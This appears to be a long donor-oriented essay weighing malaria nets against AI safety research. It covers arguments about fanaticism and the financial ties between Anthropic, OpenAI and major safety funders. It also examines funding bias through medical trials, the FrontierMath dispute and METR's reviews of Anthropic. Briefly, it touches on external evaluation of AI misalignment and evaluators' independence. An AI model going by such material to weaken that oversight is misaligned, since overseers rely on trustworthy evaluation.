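Donors who want to avoid fanaticism usually choose some form of timidity, such as ignoring probabilities below a certain threshold or holding that the total value of the world has an upper limit. Wilkinson argues that timid theories also have absurd consequences. If value has a limit, for example, the good a donor can add today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so partly on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism, though very appealing, are untenable.

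Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, isn't persuaded by Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events, because it relies on separability, the principle that what happens in a faraway galaxy can't affect which of two gambles is better here. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction, even though it sounds undeniable.

Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there.

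But an extra coin can link X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, yet together they always create twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than a pair that always creates the same number of lives as they do.

Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, because narrower versions of the principles can still support it. He writes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange". A donor can't expect philosophers to settle the matter soon, and can reasonably be wary of any argument for giving that depends on fanaticism being true.

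### Is a gift to AI safety research fanatical?

Thornley (2026) thinks that whether giving to AI safety is fanatical depends on the donor's chance of making a difference, which can be minute even if disaster is likely. Supporters of AI safety often overlook this when they say that their cause can't be fanatical because the risk from AI is several per cent, which isn't tiny. If the fate of the world depended on a coin toss, the risk would be 50%, but you still shouldn't pay much to someone who had almost no chance of affecting how the coin landed.

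Thornley nevertheless thinks AI safety passes the test, because a fairly small number of people in companies and governments make the important decisions and others have a reasonable chance of influencing them. This is a better argument for working in the field than for giving it $5,000. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, as assumed earlier, a $5,000 gift has a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. The same money spent on nets, at $5,500 per life saved, has roughly a 60% chance of saving at least one person.

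*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, so odds like those shouldn't raise suspicion of Pascal's mugging. The $5,000 gift doesn't meet that standard, because its odds are 2,000 times as long.

But ignoring all chances below one in a million would have an odd result. On the same assumptions, a foundation could give $10 million, because that would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, but two thousand people with $5,000 each would have to refuse, even though their money would buy the same research. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people don't live long enough for extreme long shots to pay off on average. Wilkinson similarly replies that how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, and long shots can pay off across all of them.

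If the risk of disaster is high, the case for AI safety also depends less on imagining enormous payoffs. Even one chance in 2 billion of preventing it is worth four lives in expectation, against 0.9 for nets, without counting anyone not yet born. If the risk were only one in a million, spending $1 billion to eliminate it would save far fewer lives than buying nets with the money. The case for AI safety would then have to rely on counting trillions of future people, and the worry about fanaticism would be much more serious.

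### If advanced AI arrives soon

Advanced AI could change what a gift to malaria prevention achieves. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health donations. It gives this as a reason to spend its health budget faster.

Even if AI is about to transform medicine, its advances would mostly come too late to save the children protected by nets bought now. A net lasts about two years, and a cure discovered in 2032 does nothing for a child who would have died in 2028. AI matters more for slow projects. A vaccine that needs ten years of development might be overtaken by a better one that AI systems design in a few months.

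Faster medical discovery would be only part of the work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for projects on global health and transformative AI, considers a "compressed 21st century" in which AI packs decades of medical progress into a few years. The main obstacles would then be regulatory approval and distribution, especially to poor people. Distribution is already a main obstacle in preventing malaria, since many households still don't have a bed net even though nets are cheap.

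AI could also change how much a saved life is worth. Suppose a small child who survives malaria would normally live 60 more years. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, the average would fall to 57.5 years. Even with a 50% chance, it would be 35. If there were also a 10% chance that AI-driven medicine extended the 60 years to 120, the average with the 5% risk would rise to 63.5. The possibility of extinction is therefore a poor reason not to buy bed nets, unless the donor thinks extinction is both very likely and very near.

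The economic benefits are less secure. If AI made everyone in Uganda rich by the time today's children grew up, most of the higher earnings that GiveWell counts there would disappear, and nets would do up to a third less good. But AI could also make poor countries poorer. *Request for Proposals* describes a future where software automates call centres and outsourced programming, which have helped countries develop. Tax revenue would shrink and health systems would weaken, leaving donors with more to do.

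Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on projects under this call, which might include research on how to weigh health against income if AI transforms the economy. For now, none of these effects is large enough to settle the choice between nets and safety research. They matter more for when to give, because if a donor saves money to buy nets in 2035, people may no longer need them or may not be alive to use them.

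### What funders and donors do

Coefficient Giving still has separate budgets, with its Navigating Transformative AI Fund covering catastrophic risks and other funds covering health. Within global health, it tries to make the last dollar do equal good wherever it is spent. In July 2026 it lowered its bar for health grants to one year of healthy life per $100, which it estimates is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's own bar was 6 times the benchmark, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good. Coefficient Giving can make this comparison because both organizations measure health and income, but there is no agreed unit for comparing health or income with AI safety.

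Coefficient Giving raised GiveWell's 2026 allocation to $1 billion partly because of the gap between the bars. The increase nearly doubles the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Its main reason for spending more this year was that it expects much more money for global health later, from Good Ventures and others, though that money depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It thinks this future funding is as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero.

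AI safety is also due to receive more than $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026, so the two causes will get similar amounts. The organisation explains each increase separately, so it doesn't seem to be following a rule that the amounts should be similar. Its leaders disagree about what counts as diversification. Alexander Berger values GiveWell's grants partly because they are safer and better supported by evidence than Coefficient Giving's own policy and research grants. Otis Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars already takes these differences into account.

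Giving What We Can lists its options by cause and leaves donors to choose among them, so its advice against splitting donations helps only those who have already compared the causes.

In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (2025), about 1,850 effective altruists rated causes by how much of the movement's resources each should get. AI risks and global health tied for first, and about 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. In 2015, global health was clearly ahead.

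Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources.

| Share of resources for | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people in the near term | about 37% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | about 35% | 38.9% | 29.7% |

Most of the rest would go to animals. The people most involved in effective altruism favour longtermist causes, perhaps because they have thought harder about the arguments or because people who already agreed with those arguments were more likely to stay. Respondents were somewhat comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a large impact, but on average they were neutral about ignoring risk altogether if that made them more likely to achieve nothing.

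The survey shows how respondents want the whole movement to divide its money, not how they divide their own. A movement can split its money evenly even if each member gives to only one cause. For example, half the donors could give everything to nets and the other half everything to AI safety research, and each donor would be following Landsburg's advice.

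## What ties link the funders of AI safety to AI companies?

AI safety research depends heavily on money from people with ties to AI companies. By Manifund's estimates for 2026, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund will supply about $1.3 billion of the field's $1.85 billion in funding, or 71%. Each has a backer, a director or an endowment directly linked to Anthropic or OpenAI. Company filings and announcements document some of these links, while the evidence for others is a statement by a spokesman or a critic.

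### Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares

Dustin Moskovitz was one of the first investors in Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. He attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times story from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. In it, a spokesman for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper estimated that the stake was now worth billions of dollars.

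The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, seems a likely holder of the shares. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleged on social media in September that Good Ventures holds them, and that their value had risen from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. Neither the spokesman nor the New York Times story confirmed this, and the only figure a newspaper has reported so far is "billions". If the $7.7 billion refers to late May, when Anthropic was worth $965 billion according to Ruwitch (2026), the stake was about 0.8% of the company. The same percentage would have been worth about $12 billion when Anthropic went public.

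The strength of the tie depends on which nonprofit received the transfer. If it was Good Ventures, then Coefficient Giving's main backer has more to spend when Anthropic does well and less when it does badly. If it was a nonprofit that has nothing to do with AI safety, the tie is much weaker. In either case, the transfer dealt only with the couple's personal profit, which is one kind of conflict of interest. People who run a foundation usually want it to have more money to give away, even if they can't keep any of it.

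Moskovitz criticises Anthropic in public. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. This is some evidence that the investment hasn't stopped him from speaking out. But a critical statement costs a shareholder much less than a grant that delays a product.

### Coefficient Giving's board

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports that he led the development of the latest version (February 2026) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models.

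Karnofsky has disclosed on a forum that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns a significant amount of Anthropic equity and some in OpenAI, but said he didn't plan to reveal how much. Anthropic's filings now allow a rough estimate of her Anthropic stake. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven founders together held about $99 billion in stock at the last private price, an average of $14 billion each. At the price of the public offering, the average was about $20 billion. If Amodei owns an equal share and gives away 80% of it, as the founders have pledged, she will keep about $4 billion.

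Karnofsky also sits on Coefficient Giving's board, according to a public listing from 2026. Tuna chairs the board, and the other members are Moskovitz, Alexander Berger and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that ICONIQ had led a $13 billion funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). In the same announcement, Makan praised Anthropic's leaders as "truly focused on the long term". Fourteen months later Anthropic was worth about eight times as much, so ICONIQ has probably made a very large profit on paper.

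Four of the five directors have invested in Anthropic, work there or belong to a firm that invested in it. Berger, the chief executive, appears to be the exception. Boards usually hire the chief executive and approve the budget, so these directors can affect the whole programme without discussing a particular grant. However, Coefficient Giving's staff investigate the grants, and these ties don't show that the directors choose grants with Anthropic in mind.

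The personal ties are older than Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell in 2010 about his 2009 donations, and he was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's staff also share social circles with the people who run safety charities. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

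### Tallinn's case for investing

The programmer Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn wrote on a forum that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. One of his reasons is that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. Another is that he gives more when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his donations most if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

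Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly. For each dollar invested, AI shares pay $1.80 if progress is quick and $0.20 if it is slow, while an ordinary investment pays $1 either way. Both pay $1 on average. But if a donated dollar does three times as much good when progress is quick, donating the proceeds of the AI shares does 40% more good on average than donating those of the ordinary investment.

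That argument has weakened as other AI investors and employees have grown rich. If AI progresses quickly, they will have far more to give, so an extra dollar from Tallinn may do less good than it would if progress were slow and safety charities were short of money. If it does only half as much good, the AI shares produce 0.55 units of good and the ordinary investment produces 0.75. An investor therefore can't assume that money will be scarcest when AI is advancing fastest.

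A critic told Tallinn that investing looks like an endorsement and makes it harder to speak out against the company later. Tallinn agreed that the endorsement was a serious concern. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed whether to invest with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He also thought it plausible that having investors known for their interest in safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he hadn't invested.

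His point about other investors is convincing. Venture capitalists were already keen on AI by 2021, so his money probably made little difference to how much Anthropic could raise. But that also means the investment itself did little for safety, and most of its benefit has to come from how he spends the profits.

FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, was another early investor in Anthropic. It put in $500 million, and the people winding up FTX sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay its customers.

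### The new money

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering has created several new pools of charitable money, and OpenAI's foundation controls another.

| Source of money | Value | Who decides how to spend it |
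|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | The seven founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's pledges | Billions, according to Dario Amodei | Each employee |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | About $220 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation | The foundation's board |

These values can change quickly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but later slipped closer to $1 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, still above the offer price, so part of that apparent fall may come from different ways of counting the shares.

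**The founders' pledge.** All seven of Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. At the last private price, a few weeks before the flotation, that was worth about $79 billion, so the pledge grew in value by roughly $33 billion without any new commitment. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. Some of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

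The founders won't lose control of the company by giving their shares away. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders set up will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. But the trust was designed to oversee Anthropic and has no say over where the founders donate.

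Anthropic adds its own shares when employees give theirs to charity. The match for early employees was 3 to 1, so someone who gave shares worth $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. About half of the staff take part, according to company figures in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The matching shares carry no votes, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when the owner sells them to an outsider. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the large cost to other shareholders as a surprise in the accounts the company showed to investors.

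Giving was part of Anthropic's culture from early on. In a hostile opinion piece, *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) cites a former employee who remembers an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that Anthropic ever made giving a condition of employment.

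In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. The fund has since received 846.8 million shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, so two such rises could bring the total to 9%.

The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, which gives it more freedom in how it spends, including on direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It also says that its safety research will stay inside the main business, because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit. It gives helping workers who lose out because of AI as an example of what the fund could do. So the fund may end up paying for little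 AI safety research, but any safety charity it does support will be taking money from Anthropic itself.

**The OpenAI Foundation** owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was worth $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

The $250 million that Manifund expects the foundation to grant in 2026 is about 0.1% of the foundation's stake. If the foundation spent 1% of its stake on AI safety each year, it would supply $2.2 billion, more than the total funding expected for the whole field in 2026. It would then be the field's largest funder, with an endowment made up largely of shares in one of the companies that AI safety researchers study.

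### Why these shares are different

Rich donors have long owned shares, and Moskovitz's Facebook fortune has paid for millions of mosquito nets. His shares give no reason to doubt the evidence on nets. If a trial in Uganda found that nets had stopped working, Facebook's share price wouldn't move, and Moskovitz would want GiveWell to find something better to fund.

AI safety research can affect the share prices of AI companies, and therefore the wealth of funders who own those shares. Suppose a foundation owns $8 billion of shares in an AI company and pays $1 million for independent tests of the company's newest model. The tests find a serious problem, the company delays the model, and its shares fall by 1%. The foundation loses $80 million, 80 times what it spent on the tests. If its $8 billion had been in a supermarket chain instead, the tests would have cost it only the $1 million.

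The sums are even larger for Anthropic's founders. A 1% fall in the share price cuts the value of their pledge by $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Someone who plans to give the money away can picture the good it would have done, so they may feel the loss as strongly as someone who plans to keep it.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

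It isn't obvious how these shareholdings influence funders. Bass alleges that the shares give funders a reason to exaggerate the danger, because fear of AI leads to regulation that suits Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the opposite accusation, that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her group because the refusal serves Anthropic's interests. Both rely on much the same facts about who owns what, and those facts don't prove either accusation. Bass also goes further than the facts allow in describing METR as on Anthropic's payroll. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

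Shared investors and friends do not guarantee agreement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the flotation, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September.

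### The same problem in health

Global health also has funders with ties like these, though they are rare among those who pay for malaria nets. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, is in a similar position to the OpenAI Foundation. It controls Novo Nordisk, which sells insulin and weight-loss drugs, and it also funds research on diabetes and obesity. If one of its grants showed that a cheap change in diet worked as well as the drugs, the foundation's main asset would lose value.

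The Wellcome Trust, one of the world's largest funders of medical research, began in 1936 as the owner of a drug company. It sold its shares in stages from 1986 and gave up the last large block in 1995, when Glaxo bought the company. Its investments are now varied enough that its research funding doesn't depend on any single company.

Drug research also has protections that AI safety research mostly lacks. A company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials, and other scientists can repeat a trial that looks suspicious. If a foundation with shares in a drug company funds a misleading study, a later trial may expose it, but there is no equivalent trial to correct a funder who backs the wrong approach to AI safety.

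The problem therefore depends on both where the money comes from and what it pays for. Some of the money that Coefficient Giving expects to have for global health may come from the rise in Anthropic's shares. Bed nets bought with that money would protect children just as well as nets bought with other money, because GiveWell doesn't have to decide whether Anthropic's models are safe.

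## Do these ties bias the research, and what can be done?

Money can bias research even when every researcher is honest. Funders choose which questions to pay for. Researchers also have reason to be careful about what they publish if they hope for another grant, a job or access to an AI company's unreleased models. These pressures are rarely recorded, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

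### How money can steer honest research

These ties probably bias research most by affecting which questions get studied. Suppose a foundation with AI shares receives two good proposals, one to make AI models refuse dangerous requests more reliably and one to study whether companies should pause training larger models. The foundation might prefer the first for a good reason, such as a clearer plan. But if most funders own similar shares and make similar choices, the field will produce many accurate papers about safer products and few about whether to build them. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Such measures have the advantage that companies are more likely to adopt them, but they also cost shareholders the least.

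Critics can drop out of the field for lack of funding, even if no one tries to silence them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how Coefficient Giving rejected a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project. The founder wrote that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The rejection isn't evidence of bias, because AI companies soon released features similar to Coordinal's tools and the grant might have achieved little. But if the funder had rejected a project because it threatened Anthropic, outsiders would also have seen only a small organisation that couldn't raise money.

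Most of Anthropic's staff can't give their shares away until 2027, and a charity that hopes to receive some also has a reason to avoid offending them now. If a critical report has a 10% chance of costing a charity a $5 million gift, the expected loss is $500,000, which may be more than the report cost to write.

Organisations that test AI models also need access to the companies' unreleased models and internal data. No law obliges companies to grant it, so a tester that publishes a harsh report might be refused access next time.

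Some charities' income may also come to depend on the share price of the companies they study. TNW points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for auditing AI would shrink just when audits might be needed more, since a company short of money may be tempted to cut corners on safety. Redwood Research, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has already seen its income fall sharply, though for reasons unrelated to share prices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that its revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to accounting, because charities often record a grant for several years' work in the year they receive it, and Redwood kept going by spending its reserves. Still, an organisation with such unstable income has a strong reason to keep its largest donor happy.

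### What medical research shows

Researchers have studied the effects of funding much more thoroughly in medicine. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. This review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

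Studies sponsored by industry were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 17% to 37%. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found only four papers that compared how often studies reported harms, too few to show a difference.

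The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as fairly as the others, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. A reader who checked the methods in the usual way would have missed the bias. Part of the gap could have another cause, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

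A newer analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked only at trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* appears to contradict this, because it finds no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria, or with nutrients that feed them. But 80% of the industry-funded trials (32 of 40) reached positive conclusions, compared with 64% of those that declared other funding (7 of 11). That gap is close to the one Cochrane found for results, and 11 trials are too few to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

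A bias like this makes favourable results less informative. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable study then has an 80% chance of working. If sponsorship makes favourable results 27% more common, and all the extra ones go to drugs that don't work, the chance falls to 63%. That is still better than the 50% chance without a study, but a patient would want a second study.

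The medical evidence applies most directly to an AI company that pays for tests of its own model. It applies less directly to a foundation that owns AI shares and funds an independent charity, because the foundation doesn't design the study or write it up. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that less is known about the effect of industry money on basic research than on clinical trials. A lot of AI safety research is closer to basic research.

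Bias is also harder to measure in AI safety than in medicine. Most reports of medical trials declare who paid, and trials of the same drug are similar enough to compare. AI safety researchers often use different models, tests and definitions even when studying the same question. It is also obvious which result the sponsor of a medical trial wants, whereas an AI company may benefit from research that makes its models look safe or frighteningly powerful.

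### The FrontierMath affair

The best-documented dispute over funding in AI testing concerns Epoch AI, a non-profit that publishes data on AI progress. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It kept the problems secret, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models had scored less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

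A month later, a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the people who wrote the problems hadn't known about the connection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the more than 60 contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had access to the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and got that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

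Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and at first said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. In its fuller account, Epoch said the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but that it had told only some of them. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

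Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed a problem or a score. The harm was that mathematicians who might have refused to work for an AI company weren't given the choice, and people who read about o3's record didn't know OpenAI owned the benchmark. OpenAI also gained an advantage over its rivals because it could test early versions of a model on the problems as often as it liked and keep whatever changes raised the score. This helps a developer even if it never trains on the answers.

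Some readers thought this betrayed contributors who had hoped to give the world early warning of dangerous abilities. Another argued that informing the public about AI progress was worth speeding up that progress somewhat. Both views are reasonable, but the mathematicians could have weighed the question for themselves if Epoch had told them in time. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

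### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR publicly contradicted Anthropic in November 2026, which testers would be unlikely to do if company money or access made them timid. In its public risk report from August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as containing a central estimate just below two and an admission that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

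METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was right to object to the public wording, because most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something well short of two. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argues that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

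The episode is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, but it isn't a clean test of bias. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR published this two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) soon brought the finding to a general audience. Regulators might have seen it as a warning, but it might also have helped Anthropic by encouraging investors to buy shares.

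METR also had a lot of room for judgement in interpreting the data. Its main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An honest evaluator could have emphasised the low end to reassure people or the high end to alarm them.

The public has to trust METR's judgement because readers can't check it for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it may even be a good reason on safety grounds.

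Anthropic's control over these reports has loosened. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it did. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's.

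In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) disputes a comparison made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between embedded evaluators and the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges argues that Anthropic could send METR away whenever it liked, which a bank can't do with its supervisors, and that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. Both points are correct, and no amount of independent funding would stop Anthropic from being able to send METR away.

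### Who pays METR?

METR takes no money from AI companies. It got its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, none of which has an obvious interest in Anthropic's share price. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

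Other links to Anthropic's investors are indirect. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Gyges traces another $10 million to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. AI companies also let METR use their models for free, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars.

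Bass goes much further, claiming that METR needs Anthropic to survive because METR's funders would fail with it. METR's list of donors doesn't support that. If Anthropic collapsed, METR would probably lose some income, but it would still have support from foundations and governments, and other companies to test.

METR's personal ties are harder to replace than its donors. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

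Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these couldn't audit the company. That standard makes sense for a mature profession, but very few people currently understand how to test the most advanced models, and most of them know one another. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would leave few people to do the testing, but barring people from testing a company where their spouse works or sits on the board would exclude far fewer.

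### Accusations from both sides

Bass argues that the funders who pay METR to assess AI also pay for journalism about AI's dangers through the Tarbell Center, which supports reporters who cover AI. In Bass's view, these funders are selling both the problem and the solution. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, have made similar accusations. On this view, frightened politicians will pass rules that a company like Anthropic can easily afford and its smaller rivals can't.

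Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic's shares created the alarm. But Bass has a point about what happened afterwards. When Anthropic's value rises, its investors have more money to spend on spreading their concerns, whether or not AI has become more dangerous. So donors shouldn't treat the growing number of AI safety groups or articles about AI risk as evidence that the risk has grown.

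Holly Elmore complains that Coefficient Giving protects Anthropic by refusing to fund PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Transformer likewise expects little of the new Anthropic money to reach PauseAI or MIRI, and more to reach groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible. Responding to the general charge that Coefficient Giving is close to Anthropic, its Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

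Coefficient Giving could have innocent reasons for turning PauseAI down. Its staff may think a pause is unachievable, or that street protests put politicians off. Moskovitz wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, so he is unlikely to object to a group just because it asks for the same thing. But a biased funder could have sent the same rejection as an unbiased one, and outsiders rarely see the reasons behind it.

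The two accusations could both be partly true, even though they sound contradictory. Funders with Anthropic shares might pay for warnings about AI and for regulation that Anthropic can accept, and turn down both people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who want to stop development. This could happen without anyone planning it, if funders gave each grant to someone whose views seemed sensible to them.

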